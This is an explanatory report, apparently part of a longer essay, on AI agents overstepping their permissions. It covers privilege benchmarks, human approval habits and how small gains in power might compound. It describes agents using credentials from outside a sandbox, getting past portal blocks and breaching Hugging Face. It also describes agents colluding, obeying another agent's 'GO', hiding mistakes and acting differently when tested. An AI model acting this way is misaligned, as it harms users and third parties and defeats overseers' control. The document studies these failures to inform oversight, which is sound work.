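Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a test called ToolPrivBench from 544 choices of this kind. Each scenario gives a model one task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. Any one of the six is enough for the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, since choosing a powerful tool would be reasonable if the weaker ones couldn't do the job. The model has up to five turns, during which low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. A model oversteps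 if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models overstepped in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

The temporary failures had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It picked a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. A person whose first two tools had failed might also try a stronger one, so those 35 cases are weaker evidence of carelessness than the 5. But connections fail often in ordinary work, and an agent that responds to each failure with a stronger tool will use strong tools routinely.

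Models also exceeded some limits more often than others. Llama-3.1-8B overstepped in 73 percent of the scenarios where the stronger tools had administrator-level rights and 74 percent of those where the tools skipped a safety check. It did so in only 28 percent of the scenarios where the tools affected more people or systems than necessary. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

Many agents work from documents called "skills", each of which explains how to do one kind of job and what the agent may do along the way. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two decisions that these agents have to make. For 600 requests about email, online shopping or files, a model had to choose one of twenty skills. For another 1,543 requests, it received the right skill and had to choose from about sixty tools. The correct answer was always the least powerful choice that would do the job,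 but more powerful choices would also work and often needed fewer details from the user.

The ten models failed to choose the right document for 35.5 to 52.7 percent of requests, mostly because they picked one that was too broad. When choosing tools, they included something unnecessary for 43.8 to 61.2 percent of requests. When a request made the necessary level of access plain, models failed to choose the right document at most 16.7 percent of the time. When a broader tool was more convenient, they failed to choose the right tools at least 75 percent of the time. They did almost as badly when a request came close to the document's limits, even though these were stated in plain language. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such limits.

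*FORTIS* also concludes that more capable models don't show more restraint, partly because GPT-5.4 had a higher failure rate than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. This conclusion is less convincing, because *FORTIS* also counts empty or unusable answers as failures. In choosing tools, GPT-5.4 gave many more unusable answers than GPT-5.4-mini but picked unnecessary tools less often (43.8 against 58.8 percent). It had the highest failure rate of the ten models but the lowest rate of overstepping.

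Claude Sonnet 4.6 took both tests. It overstepped in about 3 percent of the ToolPrivBench scenarios, according to Yang and colleagues' breakdown by type of risk, but chose unnecessary tools for 56 percent of requests in *FORTIS*. One reason for the difference is that *FORTIS* counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one. The models in *FORTIS* also had no instruction to prefer low privileges, and they only named the tools without running them. Li and colleagues wrote many of the requests to make the broader option tempting. Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of how often Sonnet would overstep in an office. But in both tests, models overstepped much more often once the narrow option became harder to use.

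### Answering permission pop-ups

A phone agent operates apps on its user's behalf by tapping the screen. Apps regularly show it pop-ups requesting access to the microphone, the contacts or the user's location. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes a test of how four models respond to these requests. In one task, the agent has to set a morning alarm, and the clock app requests microphone access so that the user can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without that access, so the agent should refuse or ask the user.

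The researchers used 67 tasks across five apps and tested each task with four different pop-up requests, one at a time, which made 268 trials per model. Only one of the four requests supported the task. Three outside experts reviewed the requests, and a majority agreed that an agent should not approve any of the unnecessary ones by itself.

| Model | Necessary requests granted | Unnecessary requests granted |
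|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 was the most careful of the four but refused nearly a third of the necessary requests.

The models' answers also depended on things that should have made little difference. In one experiment, a pop-up asked for a permission while the agent was working in the calendar app. The models granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when the pop-up named the calendar as the app asking, but never when it named a music app, although the permission and the reason given were the same. In another experiment, the pop-up stayed the same and only the task changed. The calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. The models granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during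 a calendar task. Their answers seem to have depended more on whether the request fitted what they were doing than on whether they needed it.

When an agent taps "Allow", the app gets the new permission, not the agent. The agent gains nothing beyond clearing the request from the screen, so these results are evidence of poor judgement rather than of a wish for more access. The user still loses privacy, because the clock app can use the microphone until someone revokes the permission.

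### Do instructions and training help?

In the phone study, the researchers added an instruction to ask whether the current task requires the permission. Gemini's unnecessary grants fell from 69.2 to 22.7 percent, and it still approved 94 percent of the necessary requests. A four-step checklist cut unnecessary grants to 1.5 percent or less for every model, but the models then approved only 16 to 53 percent of the necessary requests, so features the user wanted, such as an alarm, would often not work. Yang and colleagues also tried instructions, which reduced overstepping but worked less well after a tool had failed.

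General safety training doesn't reliably reduce overstepping. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a standard test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4 to 10.5 percent and the other's from 41.9 to 6.7 percent. But one model's rate of overstepping fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. This isn't surprising, because the training targets harmful requests, and finding a free hour is a harmless request whichever tool the agent uses.

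Training aimed at the problem works better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools and penalised them most for using a stronger tool without trying a weaker one. Qwen3-8B's rate of using stronger tools unnecessarily fell from 64.9 to 27 percent, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Tu and Tu's training cut excess authority to below 1 percent of trials in a small model. They also planted bait, such as secrets the task didn't require. On types of task missing from the training, the untrained model went for the bait 79 times and tried to read forbidden material 52 times, while the trained model did neither.

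These results suggest that developers could train away much of the overstepping, at least in small models and simulated tasks. But every task in ToolPrivBench can be done with a single tool. Real work often needs several tools together, some of them powerful, and it is harder to reward restraint when nobody can say exactly how much access the job requires.

### Taking access that nobody granted

AI agents have gone beyond their permissions in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results for Anthropic's Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

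The sandbox was weak on purpose, so these rates measure how readily a model takes an opportunity, not whether it could escape from a sound sandbox. This tendency varies greatly even between models from the same company, with one at 39 percent and another at 3 percent. Even 3 percent is too high for an owner to rely on the model's restraint alone. An agent that faced a hundred independent opportunities like these would have about a 96 percent chance of taking at least one. Such opportunities are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than in a test designed to provide them.

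METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to hide something, and in 5 of the 44 its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

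Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from OpenAI. A company that publishes more detail supplies more cases, so this doesn't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR also included only the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own evaluations, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

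OpenAI began its own public list after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Both models' written reasoning contains doubts about whether the action was ethical, and the second model's reasoning concludes that the money was "effectively abandoned".

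The 19 cases vary in kind. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes several from September. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. The notes were deceptive but didn't give the model any new access. In another case, an agent had found the right answer to a question about lakes, but its instructions required a web citation. It put a file on the internet without asking, so that it would have something to cite. Nothing suggests that the upload had any purpose beyond completing the answer.

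In the best-known case outside the United States, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It reached files that weren't public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. This happened on June 18, but OpenAI didn't notice until August and told the Australian government on September 10. The company says its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

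In July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious published case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of it. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, with no internet access, but they reached the internet, gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and got into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data.

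The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. During the incident, the agents communicated with one another without permission, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. These made up only 22 percent of the test, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one.

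This is strong evidence that the trouble occurred mostly where agents were stuck, as one would expect if training had taught them to get past obstacles. It doesn't show that impossible tasks are enough to cause an incident like this one. Stuck agents also work longer, which gives them more time to find each other and try riskier approaches. OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident.

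OpenAI names three other causes, one of which is that the agents were trying to cheat by looking for solutions elsewhere. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and training had rewarded it. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, also suspects that scoring programs rewarded cheating they had failed to detect. A second cause is the unauthorised communication, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

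The remaining cause is that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on another company's systems. Another agent then sent it the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although no person had approved anything. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This behaviour is the closest thing in the published record to the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although it grew out of a test the agents were trying to pass and lasted days rather than months.

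Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the correct answer. They wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it, and the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

### How much the conditions explain

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later measured how often the model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, which wasn't watching this test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to do the same thing. But both findings come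 from the company whose model caused the incident, and OpenAI checked the monitoring system against events it already knew about.

Missing safeguards matter less to the question of whether agents can escape their limits, because the sandbox was in place and OpenAI had tested it. This one incident is enough to prove that a group of agents with enough computing time could get out of a restricted environment that its owner believed was secure, and from there into another company's systems. It doesn't show that a single agent could have done it, since the agents shared discoveries and divided the work.

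ExploitGym also required the agents to attack software, though not Hugging Face's. A model asked to look for weaknesses may continue past the intended target, and this reveals less about its general tendencies than the same behaviour during ordinary work would. The Medicare and hospital-bed cases are more informative because nobody had asked for an attack. Both agents were looking up statistics, met a refusal and got round it. The tendency is therefore not confined to hacking tests, although these agents too were internal models under evaluation, not products used by customers.

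Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. In one case, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people outside the test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, internet access and had turned off the developers' safeguards, so the agents didn't break out of anything. Some of the prompts were also faulty.

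All of these results are harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or it may attack a real target because it thinks the target is fictional, in which case the test overestimates the danger. AISI examined the second possibility in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) by replaying its scenario with Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model probably didn't attack because it believed nothing was real.

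Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output stated more often that they were being tested. In the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 took outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In both tests, the improvement may be partly real restraint and partly a response to being tested, and the published rates can't separate the two.

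### Published cases and ordinary use

The number of published cases doesn't show how often agents overstep their powers. OpenAI prioritises cases that involve a new mechanism, a meaningful change in known behaviour or a challenge to assumptions about safety, so its list favours unusual cases. The company itself warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

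The same policy leaves out incidents similar to ones already disclosed. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding forum and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. The public learned of this from outside researchers. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the episode because it resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That reason is sensible if the aim is to find new problems, but measuring how common a problem is requires counting the repeats.

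Outside investigators can check only part of the record. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their inquiry covers only June 26 to July 13, while OpenAI's timeline runs from May 12 to July 19. The agents' takeover of the OpenAI research cluster falls outside the period they examined.

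Evidence from everyday use is thinner. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for users' conversations with AI systems. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user doesn't share. These incidents took place outside laboratories, so a test environment can't explain them. However, people post conversations that surprise them and rarely post the ones that go well, and a posted conversation may leave out what the user said earlier.

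OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use comes closest to giving a rate for how often agents exceed their powers. The company used its model GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of agent runs. AI News reports that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is fewer than one in ten thousand. It also reports that no alerts reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, which is some evidence that it wasn't missing obvious ones, but neither the monitor nor the employees would have caught an agent that hid its actions well.

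The most common problem in that review was that OpenAI's models could be too quick to work around restrictions while pursuing a user's goal, especially when the user's request unintentionally encouraged it. A company running a thousand similar tasks a day with similar agents could expect an alert of this severity less than once every ten days. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on newer models, with fewer safeguards and on much harder tasks, so the rate for coding work inside OpenAI may not apply to them.

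## Do people keep the limits they set?

People often loosen the limits they set for an agent. They approve its requests without reading them, tell it to stop asking, or leave it with access it no longer needs. An agent can gain many permissions in these ways without exceeding its limits.

### Approving by habit

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which for a long time asked for permission by default before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early article, reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

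This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only three requests in a hundred are bad, a careful person will approve the other 97. A better test is whether people notice a bad request when they get one. A research company working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests.

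The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The fastest clickers may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, real users would have to be several times as careful as these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

People who review agents' finished code may also become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents proposed to open-source software. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers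 weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less.

People outside the software industry also approve many of an assistant's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who were asked about every action blocked about 60 percent of these seven. Another group, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, blocked only about 40 percent. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when they were asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them.

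Some of those approvals were probably sensible. About nine in ten participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. In the rules group, 17 of the 23 people who received a request to read private messages agreed to it, which is harder to explain.

### Standing permissions

Users can easily stop permission requests by giving permanent approval. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

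Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the user had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear. Incident reports leave out the times when automatic approval did no harm, so they can't be used to measure how risky it is. They do show that unclear requests lead people to approve the wrong thing and then get tired of being asked.

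Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving reflexively (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorised. This works only if users understand what they have authorised.

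Later that month, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, had Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse let him allow messages to buyers once or always, and he chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The messages followed a template with a pickup address that Robb had entered himself. He expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer.

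Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, accepted an offer without asking Robb and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb knew nothing about the deal.

Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. That may well be right, because Muse had permission to send messages and used it. But a message can accept an offer or tell a stranger where someone lives. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Robb meant to give Muse a permission and didn't notice how much authority came with it.

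A clearer explanation of "Always" might have prevented the deal, but it wouldn't have stopped Muse from telling the buyer something false. *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, an Associated Press story in Mediafax, reports that in another case Muse suggested a price $100 below the minimum Robb had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error. Muse made mistakes, and a badly understood permission let them reach a buyer before Robb could see them.

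### Access that nobody withdraws

Suppose an engineer builds the office agent as a prototype and gives it access to the manager's whole mailbox, because this is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. The demonstration goes well, and the company starts using the agent. The engineer moves to another project, and six months later the agent still has access to the whole mailbox.

Agents are likely to accumulate unneeded access even in a careful company. When an agent lacks access it needs, its work stops and somebody grants the access. Access it doesn't need causes no such interruption, so it stays in place unless someone has the job of looking for it. This could help explain why, in the study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, almost all automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

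Employees may also widen an agent's access to get round their own company's rules. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a company whose official connection seemed to stop an AI assistant from reading internal documents. An employee asked the assistant whether a different kind of credential would work, and the credential worked. The case comes from a firm that sells security software, so it has an interest in publicising such problems, but the case shows that the person holding the credentials isn't always the one who set the limit.

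Withdrawing an AI agent's access late still helps, but it doesn't undo everything. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

### Trust that grows with good results

Users also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The Decoder reports that the longest stretches of work without a person's input grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Anthropic notes that this growth was steady across model releases, and that it would have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause.

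Some of this may be people changing a cautious default that never suited them, as the study acknowledges. Some of the trust is probably justified. A programmer who has watched an agent make a thousand harmless edits has evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but much less evidence that the agent can safely manage a customer database.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can be better supervision, because people who aren't constantly answering requests can pay more attention to the important ones. But interrupting only helps if the person notices in time, so it can stop a program that is slowly going in the wrong direction but can't bring back a deleted file that had no backup.

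Many people appear to relax some limits and keep others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 34 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Yet 77 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56 percent said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. People may overstate their own care, so they could be less careful in practice than these figures suggest.

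### Letting software approve

If people approve almost everything, software may screen actions better than they do. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August. In this mode, a separate check blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems, and allows the rest.

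In the experiment with professional testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, but that doesn't easily explain a gap as large as the one in the experiment.

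Auto mode is a tighter limit for someone who had turned off all the requests. While it is on, it also sets aside the broadest standing rules, such as the one for Python. For someone who read every request, it may be a looser limit, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each step when the agent's work affects other teams.

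### Competition

Even people who would prefer tight limits may find that the limits put them at too great a disadvantage. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for a person to carry out or approve each step is slow. A system that can act can also learn better, since it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

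The first reason gets stronger as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an agent 60 steps of 10 seconds each, and a person needs 50 seconds to approve each step. The job takes ten minutes without approval and an hour with it. If a new model is ten times as fast and the person still needs 50 seconds per step, the job takes one minute without approval and 51 minutes with it. Approval now makes the job take 51 times as long, up from six times with the old model.

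In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this point. They expect that if a product requires human approval of every action, the approval will become a rubber stamp or the product will lose out to a less safe one. They also call letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". But they consider approval of every action an extreme form of oversight, and think the risk of losing control will discourage companies from giving up other forms.

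Competition doesn't affect all limits equally. A sandbox doesn't make an agent wait for anyone. Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside one cut permission requests by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Spending caps and tools for undoing mistakes also take little time. Such limits have other drawbacks, and Davidovich and colleagues found that strict policies made agents fail more tasks. But a company can keep these limits without falling far behind its competitors in speed.

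Companies have a commercial reason to loosen limits on access as well as on approval. An agent that can reach a user's email, calendar and bank account is more useful than one that can reach only the calendar. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Engadget that users "have to get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more" (*Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). Meta's Muse had competitors within weeks. *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI released a similar service called dots and that Anthropic began testing one called Duet. If users choose the agent that does the most for them, a company that asks for little access may lose customers.

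### Losing influence without a broken rule

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about competition. They argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if every AI system does what its owner wants and none tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to look after them. Changes in one area then affect the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to unemployed voters, and the companies can use their wealth to influence laws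 and public opinion. Anyone who doesn't hand work over to AI risks losing to a competitor who does.

Something similar could happen on a small scale in the office. If the agent arranges every meeting for two years, the company may stop employing a secretary. The manager can still revoke the agent's permissions at any time, but doing so is now much harder because nobody else knows how to do the job.

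Earlier machines replaced a great deal of labour without making people powerless. Farm workers replaced by tractors, for example, kept some bargaining power because employers needed them for other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' concern is that AI might do those other jobs too. People would still have votes and property, but whether these would protect them without that bargaining power is a question about whole societies, and figures on how programmers answer permission requests are little help in answering it.

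### Tightening after incidents

People sometimes tighten the limits they set. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Robb sharply reduced Muse's access to his apps after the keyboard sale.

Companies have also reacted by announcing tighter controls. Mint reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company said it was isolating its tests more strongly, restricting their internet access, controlling access to its models more tightly and adding monitoring. It announced similar measures after the breach of the Australian government's Medicare portal. Anthropic said in August that it was setting explicit boundaries for its tests and adding monitoring that can intervene while they run.

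Meta promised a clearer version of the request that Robb had misunderstood. In November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) said that every purchase needs the user's approval and that users can choose how long a permission lasts for other tasks. Meta doesn't present these rules as a response to Robb's case, and Muse already asked before making purchases when it launched.

Other companies can impose limits that an agent's owner can't relax. Amazon blocked Muse from its site on September 20, and the restaurant booking service Resy has locked out people whose agents kept checking for tables, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*.

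These restrictions are real, but OpenAI's apply mainly to its own tests. The dots it began selling in the autumn work continuously and can connect to workplace software. A company can tighten access where an incident happened and widen it elsewhere in the same few months, so counting announcements of new safeguards won't show whether agents have more or less access overall.

### What data would settle it

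A rising approval rate can mean that people have stopped looking or that agents have got better, so it has to be combined with other figures. If *N* is the number of requests, *d* the share that are dangerous and *c* the share of dangerous ones that people catch, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

*N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous at first, and the user catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous action gets through per 10,000 requests. Later, the agent has improved so that only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, but the user has almost stopped paying attention and catches just 10 percent of those. An average of 0.9 dangerous actions now get through per 10,000 requests, so the user is slightly safer than before. But if the agent also makes ten times as many requests, about nine dangerous actions get through.

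Anthropic's experiment measured *c* for hired testers on one occasion. To see whether people are keeping control, companies would need to plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in the work of real users, with their consent, and repeat this as the users gain experience. They would also need to publish how often agents make dangerous requests and how severe the consequences are. Yu and colleagues' results would be much easier to interpret with figures on how many defects were later found in the code reviewers approved.

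To track access, a company could record which permissions each agent holds, which it has used in the past month, and how many the company has withdrawn. If people are learning well from experience, agents should gain permissions they use and lose ones they don't. If access is only accumulating, the share of unused permissions will keep growing. If the company tightened limits after an incident, the same records would show whether those limits were still in place a year later.

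None of these figures would show the kind of dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, which could exist even if every permission were in use and every request harmless. A company could test for it by switching its agents off for a day and seeing which work its staff could still do.

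## Could small gains add up to catastrophic power?

An office agent that copies a forgotten access key for the company's inbox has exceeded its permissions, but it is nowhere near able to threaten a society. The key stops working as soon as someone changes it. To become dangerous on that scale, the agent would have to keep its access while people looked for it, get its own money and computing time, influence people or machines that can act in the physical world, and survive the response once someone noticed.

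Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that even very capable systems could fail at these steps. A lab that notices an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but getting rid of it is much harder once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Different kinds of gains can also reinforce each other. A system with money can buy computing time to run more copies of itself, which can then earn more money.

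### A simple model of growth

Whether small gains add up depends on how much each one contributes to the next. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a system's first gain is 1 unit and every later gain is *g* times the one before. After *n* steps the total is

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

as long as *g* isn't exactly 1. If *g* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g) and never passes it. With *g* = 0.5 the limit is 2, so the system never gets more than twice its first gain. If *g* is 1 or more, there is no limit. With *g* = 1.1 the total is about 57 after 20 steps, and the gains are still getting bigger.

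Growth without a limit can still be slow. Suppose a system starts with one rented server and earns enough each month to rent 10% more servers the next month. It would have about six servers in the twentieth month and would take about twelve years to reach a million. If it could double its servers every month, it would pass a million in less than two years.

In practice *g* would change as the system grew. If it stayed at 1.1 for 20 steps and then fell to 0.5, perhaps because the system had run out of paid work, the total would level off at about 63. A *g* just below 1 isn't necessarily safe either, since 0.99 gives a limit of 100. The expectation that AI systems' power will stay limited therefore depends on the total levelling off somewhere harmless, while the expectation of a catastrophe depends on *g* staying high for long enough. The model also measures everything in one unit, but a system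 with plenty of money may still have no way into a power station.

### What would make the gains shrink or grow

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that capability need not become power, which amounts to claiming that *g* is low outside the computer. They give the example of electricity in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

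*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, uses the Manhattan Project to make a similar point. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A system with all the physicists' skill would still have needed those plants. But the US government built them because scientists had convinced it that a bomb was possible. Skill can therefore attract resources if the people who control those resources support the plan.

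The article also cites research showing that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress gets harder like this, gains shrink unless effort grows. Chip companies increased their effort by hiring more researchers. An AI system that can do research might increase the effort much faster by running more copies of itself.

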